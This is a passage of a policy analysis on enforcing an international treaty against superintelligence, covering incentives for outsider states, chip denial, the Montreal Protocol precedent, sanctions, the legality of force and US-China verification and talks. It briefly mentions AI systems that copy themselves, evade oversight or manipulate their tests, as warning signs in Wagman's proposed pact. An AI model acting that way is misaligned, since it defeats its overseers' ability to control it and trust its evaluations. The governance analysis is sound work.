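A government that ratifies a treaty only if its rival is also bound protects itself but gives the rival little reason to join. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, describes two such offers. In 1992 the European Community proposed a carbon tax on condition that the other industrialised countries adopted one too, and at the Kyoto talks five years later Europe offered to cut its emissions by 15% if the others did the same. The others refused both times, so Europe dropped the tax and settled for a cut of 8%.

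Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented, so most treaties instead regulate how their members deal with outsiders. SPREP's *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023), from the Pacific islands' environment programme, describes two common kinds of rule. One requires members to encourage outsiders to join, and the other requires them to restrict trade with outsiders that do not meet the treaty's standards. MIRI's 2025 treaty drafts extend the measures against outsiders to sabotage and military force.

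The two-state example can show what each measure does. Suppose an outsider can join for a payoff of 3 or race against a coalition that has stopped. Racing yields the prize if the outsider succeeds and 1 if the members thwart it. With a prize of 4, the outsider should race only if it estimates its chance of success at more than two in three. With a prize of 10, the threshold falls to two in nine.

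| What the members add | Chance of success needed to race, prize of 4 | Chance needed, prize of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% |
| A reward for joining worth 1 | Racing never pays | 33% |
| The same reward, and sanctions costing 1 | Racing never pays | 44% |

Rewards and sanctions raise the chance of success that an outsider needs. Withholding chips, sabotage and air strikes reduce the chance it has.

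### Rewards for joining

Scher and colleagues call access to AI infrastructure the natural incentive to join. In an essay on countries that stay outside, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which produced the November draft, says members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, and richer members would give poorer ones technical help and share their costs. For a country with no frontier developer, reliable access to today's models could easily be worth more than a remote chance of building superintelligence.

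The team also wants to remove a burden of joining. Members have to monitor non-members, and early on a few members would have to monitor many countries. This would be hardest for small countries, which have small economies and little intelligence infrastructure. The team expects the United States, China and other large economies to do most of the early monitoring.

To use computing power as a reward for joining, members would need to reserve some for newcomers and keep outsiders from getting it. The November draft lets outsiders rent monitored chips over the internet, so a country could get much of the reward without joining. If members ended those rentals, their cloud companies would lose customers. Members would also have to convince a newcomer that its access would last, which became harder when the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models in 2026.

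### Why companies would lobby against joining

The MIRI team expects companies both inside and outside member states to oppose membership. Companies in a member state would have to pay for monitoring and safety measures, so less careful foreign competitors could undercut them. Companies outside could make huge profits by getting closer to superintelligence, without being liable for the damage if a misaligned system killed everyone. Even a responsible company in a country considering membership might oppose joining, because it would worry about competing with less careful companies.

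To draw in outside states, the team mainly proposes that members ban imports of AI services from them. If members made up 80% of world demand, an outside company would lose access to that share of the market and might start lobbying its own government to join. The ban would protect members' companies from cheap foreign competition at home, but not in countries that stayed out.

In climate policy, Barrett distinguishes trade restrictions that offset the advantage of producers who face no limits from those meant to coerce a government into joining. An offsetting border tax has to match the emissions behind each product, which are hard to calculate, while a coercive restriction can be much cruder. An import ban on AI services would serve both purposes without any calculation, but it would be hard to apply to open-weight models, because customs officers can't stop a file that thousands of people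 have already copied. It also wouldn't affect a company that kept its best model private and used it to build the next one.

Chipmakers in member states would have reason to lobby against a treaty that barred sales to all non-members, at least until enough countries had joined to make up for the lost sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has already criticized similar American export controls on China, which he called a failure in May 2025.

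### Withholding chips and expertise

AI chips have an unusually narrow supply chain. The MIRI team points to TSMC's plants, ASML's machines and high-bandwidth memory, a market dominated by SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, the team thinks it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could together cut off nearly any country without help from others. But each government would have to tell some of its most important companies to turn away business, and an outsider could still get finished chips if just one government allowed their sale.

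American chip controls on China up to 2026 show how far such pressure can go. Huawei still produces far less than Nvidia, despite a long national effort to replace foreign suppliers. But smugglers had brought in the equivalent of at least 290,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. With a tenth of that number, a smaller state outside the coalition could perform 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times MIRI's training limit, in about 40 days at the chips' rated speed. China has opposed the American controls, but if it joined a coalition, its customs officers would also be looking for smugglers.

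Scher and colleagues expect an outsider's chips to wear out and become obsolete, gradually shrinking its stock of useful hardware. Better algorithms would counteract this loss. If an outsider lost a fifth of its chips each year while training methods improved threefold, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, its effective computing power would multiply by 2.4 each year. It would shrink only if methods improved by less than 25% a year. They concede that algorithms could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage, but think a state with few chips would need many years of research to reach that point.

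Members would therefore also have to withhold expertise. The draft's "do-not-assist" rules would bar their citizens and companies from funding, hosting, teaching or equipping banned research anywhere. A researcher who moved to an outside state to continue such work would risk arrest. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and think that only hundreds are critical. Such a small group is easier to track, but an outside state would also need to recruit very few of them. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget.

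The draft also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire. The International Science and Technology Center did something similar from 1994, finding peaceful work for Soviet nuclear scientists. This would be cheap compared with almost any other measure here. Paying a few hundred critical researchers even a million dollars a year each would cost hundreds of millions, far less than the largest AI companies spend on data centres.

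### Trade pressure under the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent for trade pressure. Because of its two-thirds entry rule, members accounted for most of the market for the controlled chemicals when it took effect in January 1989. The trade rules in *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme, then took effect in stages. Members had to stop importing the first group of chemicals from non-members in 1990 and exporting them to non-members in 1993. They later had to ban imports of listed products containing the chemicals, unless they had formally objected to the list. They also promised not to subsidise exports of equipment that would help non-members make the chemicals.

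Two other clauses made these rules fairer and harder to evade. An outsider could keep trading if it submitted its data and a meeting of the members found it in full compliance with the limits. A country that joined the protocol but had not accepted the controls on a particular chemical still counted as an outsider for that chemical. An AI treaty could copy both clauses. The first would suit a government that was willing to be inspected but could not join for political reasons, such as Taiwan's.

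A ban on trade between members and non-members puts more pressure on outsiders as membership grows. Suppose 101 equal countries all trade with one another, and complying with the treaty is as bad for each as losing 20 trading partners. If 40 of the other 100 have joined, joining is equivalent to losing 80 partners (60 from the ban and 20 from complying), while staying out means losing only 40, so a country stays out. If 70 have joined, joining is equivalent to losing 50 partners and staying out means losing 70, so it joins. The two options are equally bad when 60 have joined. When fewer than 50 have joined, the ban makes joining less attractive than it would be with no ban.

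An AI coalition could reach its tipping point much sooner because the supply of chips is so concentrated. A country that joined the four governments above would keep its chip supply even if nobody else had joined, while one that stayed out would lose nearly all new supply. This is the strongest argument that chip denial could work with few members.

The Montreal Protocol started with 46 countries, including all the major producers of ozone-depleting chemicals, and every country had joined by 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. The council credits a club-like arrangement that gave members free trade and poorer members financial help as well. In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, Barrett contrasts the protocol, which banned trade in the chemicals with non-members, with climate agreements that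 leave countries free to benefit from others' efforts. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* describes a narrower purpose for the trade limits: stopping factories from moving to non-member countries. It says the Multilateral Fund, agreed in 1990, was meant to encourage developing countries to join.

China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the fund had been agreed but before the export ban began. The money probably influenced them, and the approaching ban may have too, but the dates don't show how much each mattered.

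In *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, Sandler and Murdoch doubt that the early cuts needed cooperation. They found that countries' reductions in the late 1980s were consistent with each acting in its own interest, and that national income and measures of public taste explained most of the differences. On this account, rich countries that wanted less skin cancer would have cut anyway. This is a serious objection to crediting the treaty with the first reductions, but it is less relevant to the trade rules, which took effect only in 1990, and it can't show why countries joined later.

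Trade limits don't always persuade important countries to join a treaty. *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla* (Shepherd, 2014) notes that the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species and the Basel Convention on hazardous waste also restrict trade with outsiders, though their designs are quite different. The United States signed the Basel Convention in 1990 but has never ratified it. It still trades waste with other rich countries under a separate agreement, which the convention allows members to make with outsiders. An AI treaty that allowed similar side agreements on chips might also give a powerful outsider less reason to join.

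Ozone was an easier problem than superintelligence in two ways. Companies soon developed substitutes for the banned chemicals, so a country that joined could still have refrigerators. For a government that wants superintelligence for military power, existing and specialised AI models are at best a partial substitute. The ozone layer could also survive some cheating, while a similar amount could make a ban on superintelligence fail completely. In the mid-1990s, industry estimates suggested that as much as a fifth of the CFCs in use might have come from the black market, which threatened to delay the layer's recovery.

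### Sanctions and the nuclear holdouts

Sanctions go further than trade limits because they punish an outsider in areas unrelated to the treaty, such as banking, oil or travel. Scher and colleagues at MIRI want to use them, along with visa bans, on countries that have many chips and refuse to join. They cite the sanctions on North Korea as an example, but acknowledge that these did not stop it. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006, and it has tested five more since, despite severe sanctions.

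The three nuclear-armed states that never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have mostly faced only limited or temporary penalties. After India's test in 1974, supplier countries formed a group to restrict nuclear exports. India tested again in 1998, and the United States imposed sanctions but lifted most of them within about three years. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from their main restriction, although it still had not joined the treaty. Pakistan lost American aid in 1990, tested in 1998 and got aid back in 2001, when the United States wanted its help in Afghanistan. Israel has never acknowledged its weapons and has faced no comparable sanctions.

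American pressure over nuclear weapons worked better on South Korea, which depended on American troops, than on North Korea, India or Pakistan. South Korea ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and gave up its weapons programme at Washington's insistence. A state outside a treaty is easiest to pressure when it depends on the country applying the pressure and has no other protector. North Korea had China's protection, and the United States wanted other things from India and Pakistan more than it wanted them to sign.

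An AI coalition might be stronger than the nuclear one in this respect, because if the United States and China were both committed members, an outsider could no longer turn to one for protection from the other, and Russia could not replace the chips it lost. But both would have to keep up the pressure on outsiders even when it hurt their other interests. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Coalition* compares the agreement to wartime alliances between enemies, such as China's Nationalists and Communists against Japan, or the parallel American and Iranian campaigns against Islamic State. Those partners faced armies that were already attacking, whereas an outsider's data centre would look much less threatening and might belong to a valued trading partner.

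The nuclear regime can tolerate a few failures. Four of the world's nearly 200 states have nuclear weapons outside the regime, and this has not caused a nuclear war. Scher and colleagues consider the creation of even one superintelligence by an outsider comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. By that standard, an AI treaty with the nuclear regime's record would have failed four times. Sanctions would be useful mainly for delaying outsiders, though the delay can be long. Pakistan tested its first bomb 26 years after starting its weapons programme in 1972.

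### Sabotage and air strikes

Sabotage would lower an outsider's chance of success without an open attack. The usual example is Stuxnet, computer code that the United States and Israel reportedly used to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. It delayed the programme, but Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed by late 2013. Members relying on sabotage would need good intelligence about each hidden project and would probably have to attack it repeatedly.

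Members would also have to trust one another's ability to stop an outsider. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that if members discover an outsider racing for superintelligence and aren't sure they can stop it, those with enough chips may abandon the agreement and race too. Failed sabotage could therefore break up the coalition as well as alert the outsider.

Air strikes would require members to know where the chips were and be willing to risk a war. Scher and colleagues cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, after Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. Their list omits the 2003 American and British invasion of Iraq over weapons it no longer had. The MIRI team's essay treats Iran as a state trying to build nuclear weapons, but the US intelligence community told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building one.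 A large training run might be even harder to judge than a weapons program, because commercial models and dangerous ones use the same chips.

### Whether force against outsiders would be legal

Refusing to sell chips is usually lawful, since states may generally choose their trading partners, and trade agreements contain exceptions for national security. But Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state, including bombing. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

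Scher and colleagues base Article XII, their clause on protective actions, on the right of self-defense. They argue that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every state, and that the danger may be so large and fast that a state has to act before any attack. They want to say so openly because deterrence works better when outsiders know what to expect, and because written rules may prevent abuse. They also cite Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent, but under that chapter the Security Council, not individual governments, has the power to order force.

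Many international lawyers accept that a state may strike first if an attack is about to begin. They often cite the test that Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, proposed after British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in 1837. The need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run that takes months and might produce a dangerous system would hardly meet this test. Its owners would probably be trying to make a useful product, which is difficult to call an armed attack.

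Israel made a similar argument in 1981, when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it could start working. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. In 2004, a panel appointed by UN secretary-general Kofi Annan advised states that feared a more distant threat to take their evidence to the Council.

Defenders of pre-emption reply that an attack should count as imminent when the last chance to prevent it is about to pass. This argument is stronger for superintelligence than it was for Osirak, because a superintelligent system might be impossible to stop once it was running. But any state that feared a rival's AI could make the same argument, including one that mainly wanted to destroy a competitor's industry.

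The members could not avoid these objections by agreeing among themselves, because Article 103 of the UN Charter makes duties under the Charter override those in any other treaty. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention also makes a treaty void if it was procured by an unlawful threat of force, so a government that ratified to avoid being bombed could later claim that it had never been bound.

The Security Council can lawfully impose obligations on states that refuse to join a treaty, because its binding decisions apply to every UN member. In 2004, Resolution 1540 required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, whatever treaties they had joined. A resolution against superintelligence would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. It could therefore bind India or Israel over their objections, but not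 any of those five, which could veto it.

### Smaller states and nuclear-armed ones

If the United States and China both joined an AI treaty, up to seven nuclear-armed states might still be outside it, and threats of force would be least believable against them. Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons when they were bombed, and nobody has bombed North Korea's weapons sites since its first nuclear test. Members would instead have to rely on withholding advanced AI chips. That should be enough for some time against North Korea or Pakistan, and probably against Russia, since none of them can make such chips.

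China would be much harder to pressure if it stayed outside. Yudkowsky was willing to risk nuclear war to destroy a rogue data centre, but Beijing would probably doubt that an American president would be. Suppose China gave its own project a 60% chance of success and thought there was a 5% chance that an American strike would stop it. The threat would lower its chance of success to 57%, still well above the 44% beyond which racing for a prize of 10 is the better choice, even with rewards and sanctions. China might also respond by moving its chips underground, where inspectors would later struggle to find them. Export controls have clearly slowed China but haven't stopped it.

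If the United States stayed outside, almost none of these measures would work. It has most of the world's AI computing power and designs most of the chips. A coalition could do serious damage by withholding TSMC's processors and Korean memory, but Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence.

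## Whether the United States and China would accept these terms

No coalition could force the United States or China into a treaty, so each would have to decide that joining was better than staying out. Most of the proposals would require both countries to admit inspectors and limit what their own companies can train. A treaty would probably also have to give the two countries an equal say for both to sign it.

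### What each government would have to accept

The United States has more experience with inspections than China. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, let each side carry out up to 18 inspections a year. China has never let another country inspect its nuclear forces, although it has hosted hundreds of international inspections at its chemical plants. Letting American officials read training code at DeepSeek or Alibaba would be a much larger concession than allowing those chemical plant inspections.

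Congress might also resist. In the 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, it let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. If senators wanted the same exception in an AI treaty, China would surely claim it too, and each government could keep inspectors away from the sites its rival most wanted to see. MIRI's November draft, which lets either power veto an inspection, may be closer than a stricter text to what both would ratify.

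A common training limit would also require different sacrifices from the two countries. American companies have far more chips than Chinese ones and would have to idle or redirect more of them, while China would give up its chance to catch up. China refuses three-way nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia on the grounds that their arsenals are much larger than its own. If it applied the same argument to AI, it would expect American laboratories to stop first.

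An equal voice should appeal to China more than to the United States, which would be sharing control with a country it believes it is ahead of. But in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. A two-member council that withheld chips from all other countries would closely fit that description, and China would have to explain to other developing countries why it had joined.

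### When the rival counts as having joined

A government that will stop only once its rival has joined needs to decide what counts as joining.

| What the rival does | What this provides | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signs | A promise not to defeat the treaty's purpose | It never ratifies |
| Ratifies | A legal duty once the treaty is in force | It breaks the treaty in secret |
| Declares its chips | A list to compare with sales records and intelligence | It leaves some out |
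| Passes inspections | Evidence that the declared sites comply | It trains at a hidden site |

Signing a treaty would not be enough to show that either country accepted its terms. Both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and neither has ratified it. Ratification would mean more, but its significance would differ between the two countries. In the United States it would be slow, but it would show broad support because it requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. China's legislature would approve whatever the Communist Party's leaders wanted, perhaps within weeks, so its vote would reveal little about how long those leaders meant to comply.

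A declaration of chips would be more useful, but it would have to be nearly complete. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that China has roughly 2 million H100-equivalents. If it left out 5%, the undeclared 100,000 could exceed MIRI's training limit in under three hours and reach a hundred times that limit in about 12 days. A full declaration would also require China to admit to the smuggling. A treaty could encourage honesty by barring questions about how a country got its chips.

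Inspections offer the most assurance but take the longest. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet medium-range missiles, the first inspections began a month after the treaty took effect and lasted two months. AI inspectors might need longer because they would have to examine software as well as count hardware. If the halt could begin only after they finished, the leading country could keep training by obstructing them. A workable rule might start the halt when both countries had passed their first inspections, and let either withdraw from the agreement if that had not happened within, say, six months.

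### Which checks are ready

Two studies from 2025 examine what inspectors could verify. Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to oversee AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They conclude that states could eventually use these methods to verify rules on large-scale AI, but that nobody has yet built or stress-tested much of the technology. Ben Harack and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can verify it.

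Methods that rely on people could start first, because they mainly require laws and trained staff. Governments can also look for large data centres in satellite images, compare chipmakers' sales records with each country's declaration, and count the chips at declared sites. These checks might reveal a big undeclared data centre, but they cannot show what a declared one is computing.

A shutdown of every AI data centre would be easier to verify, because idle chips draw little power. But the MIRI drafts let companies keep running old models, so inspectors would have to distinguish running a model from training one. In large training runs, thousands of chips usually exchange data constantly, which a device on the network cables might detect. However, companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time generating trial answers, and that looks more like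 ordinary use. Inspectors could read the software instead, but they might learn commercial secrets. Monitoring equipment that still needs development is meant to identify training without exposing those secrets.

The two-state example shows roughly how much these gaps matter. If each of the six methods independently has a 20% chance of catching a cheat, together they have a 74% chance. The three that rely on people have a 49% chance, which is above the one-in-three threshold for deterring cheating when the prize is 4. Both figures are below the 78% needed when the prize is 10. A project at a closed military site might evade several methods at once, so the real chance of detection could be lower.

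### A pact between governments that distrust each other

Wagman thinks the two governments could make a pact without trusting each other, provided they leave out subjects they will not agree on soon, such as censorship, surveillance and military use. Both have an interest in not losing control of systems that can copy themselves, evade oversight or help cause a biological or cyber catastrophe. They would choose warning signs in advance, and if those signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, they would slow or pause specified kinds of development.

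Wagman's argument is sound up to a point, since a state needs evidence of what its rival is doing more than it needs goodwill. However, most of her warning signs appear inside a laboratory. A foreign government might notice an unusual increase in chip use from outside, but it could hardly tell how much AI research a model was doing by itself or whether a model had tried to manipulate its tests. Wagman recognises that Amodei's embedded evaluators would not solve this problem between rivals. Her pact might therefore require more intrusive inspections than a simple compute limit would.

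Wagman once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and includes both the United States and China. Experts from member countries review one another's controls and publish the results, and a country with serious failings may be put on a list that makes banks wary of dealing with it. The system works without much trust, but it has never listed the United States or China. An AI pact would need a penalty that worked against these two countries, its strongest members.

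Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, a polemic against the employees' statement of July 2026, argues that no pact with China could work. It says that AI gives off no gas for satellites to measure and that no inspectors could check companies under an authoritarian government. It calls such an agreement "unverifiable by its nature" and predicts that it would slow only the United States.

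Authoritarian governments have accepted foreign inspection before. From 1988 the Soviet Union let American inspectors watch the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk. China gave way on a commercial matter in 2022, after an American law had threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. It let American regulators examine the work of the companies' auditors, which it had refused to do for years, and that December the regulators reported complete access. This is close to what Wagman recommends, because the Chinese government accepted checks once refusing them became expensive.

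The auditors, however, were known firms with files to examine. A secret training project could be anywhere, and inspectors can never prove that none exists. This is a fair objection to a pact that must catch every small violation, but it applies much less to one meant to prevent training runs on 100,000 chips. The problem also affects both countries, since Chinese inspectors couldn't be certain that they had seen every American laboratory.

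### What the two governments have said

In September 2026, shortly after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced regular talks on AI. The White House promised that the talks would take place by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Both governments said the purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. The American statement refers throughout to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI, so the two governments would need to define the subject of their talks before anyone could draft a ban.

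Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the US-China dialogue is not arms control because it has no means of verification or enforcement. It does not oblige either country to slow down or to show the other anything.

The plans for November went slightly further. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. Common tests would help a treaty like Barten's, under which each country's institute has to interpret the other's findings. But sharing methods does not give either country access to the other's models.

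Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also gives the account from China's official news agency, in which Xi spoke more generally of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. If Bessent's account is right, the leaders extended a principle that Xi and President Biden had endorsed in 2024 only for nuclear weapons. The principle restricts how armies use AI but does not limit what companies can train.

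On the same day, Trump opposed "globalist" regulation of AI and anything else that might control or restrain it, though he added that the technology had some bad elements and needed careful management, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts his speech with Xi's appeal to work together on safety.

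This objection is broader than his usual one, that restraint would help China. A treaty that takes effect only if China joins could answer the usual objection, but it cannot satisfy a president who opposes any restraint on AI, even one that binds China equally. He might still see a deal between two leaders as different from globalist regulation, and he apparently did accept a limit on military use. For now, though, the American position rules out a halt under any of the terms proposed since 2023.

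China's position is more open to coordination, but it isn't an offer to stop. Beijing wants humans to keep control of AI and insists that safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers. Both views are compatible with Chinese companies training ever larger models. Still, judging by Trump's speech, China would be easier to approach than the United States, especially if a treaty relaxed export controls in return for inspections.

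The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington tightened access to AI technology days before Trump and Xi met, and that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The MIRI draft treaty would instead let China buy monitored chips if it joined. The new controls make that offer more valuable, but they also give Beijing reason to suspect that Washington would later find an excuse to withhold the chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

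### Proposals from American and Chinese experts

Two participants in an unofficial dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University published more specific ideas in September, in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). The paper gives one American and one Chinese perspective, so it is not a jointly agreed text. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* gives the main terms.

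Melanie Sisson of Brookings would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would forbid AI to decide independently to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals, which would not limit AI training.

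The hotline could still help a halt last. If each year carried a 5% chance of a false alarm serious enough to end the treaty, the treaty would have a 36% chance of surviving twenty years. If a hotline resolved half of these alarms, the chance would rise to 60%. But this benefit depends on officials answering the calls. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom The Straits Times also cites, points out that Chinese officials refused American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She expects no Chinese official to respond before the top leadership has settled on a position, which may take days.

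In *From Geneva* (2026), Brookings attributes the survival of the unofficial dialogue to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". That supports Wagman, although talking demands much less of both governments than stopping. Tsinghua CISS, the university's security centre, recommends that the official talks begin with misuse by non-state actors such as terrorists. Both governments can agree on that without restraining themselves. But keeping strong models from terrorists might require cloud companies to identify their customers, and the same records would later help inspectors enforce a halt.

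The Geneva Centre for Security Policy likewise favours small practical steps. Its paper *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* suggests reporting incidents within about 72 hours. In the Hugging Face case, a deadline counted from the break-in would have passed before OpenAI noticed anything, while one counted from when OpenAI noticed would have left it enough time. A reporting rule therefore also needs to require monitoring for incidents.

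Nuclear diplomacy offers little encouragement for a larger treaty. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, and Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) expresses doubt that the old treaty-based approach can work among three nuclear powers of similar standing. It describes measures that address AI and nuclear weapons together as more promising. Agreement on such measures would show that the United States and China can settle on common rules, but not that they would allow each other to inspect their laboratories.

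### Sanders's call for a treaty and his bill

On 12 September, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Trump and Xi to use the September summit to negotiate a treaty that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, Zee News (2026) reports. He thought Amodei's call to slow down did not go far enough. His proposal would avoid a pause by the United States alone, since the two leaders would negotiate it together, but he did not say whether American companies should wait for China to ratify the treaty before pausing.

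Sanders described superintelligence as an AI mind smarter than any human and able to operate independently "beyond our control". Under a treaty that used those words, either government could claim that its own system was under control and therefore outside the ban, and the other could not check the claim without examining the system.

Eleven days later, Sanders unveiled a bill for a domestic ban. Maura Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. She mentions no requirement that China or any other country adopt a similar ban. A law on those terms would bind American companies whatever their Chinese rivals did, though, like ControlAI's ban, it would cost the American companies little at first.

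Such a law might also reassure Beijing more than an American signature on a treaty. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties without a vote in Congress, as Trump did with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, but only Congress can repeal a law. China would still want to see how the new department enforced it.

Members of Congress who feared that the United States would stop alone could amend the bill so that some duties began only when the president certified that China had accepted equivalent limits and inspections. That would protect American companies but leave the decision to a politician. Under a 2015 law, the president had to certify every 90 days that Iran was keeping its nuclear agreement. Trump declined to do so in October 2017 and left the agreement the following May, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the agreement's limits.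 China would probably want inspectors, rather than the American president, to decide whether it had passed a similar test.
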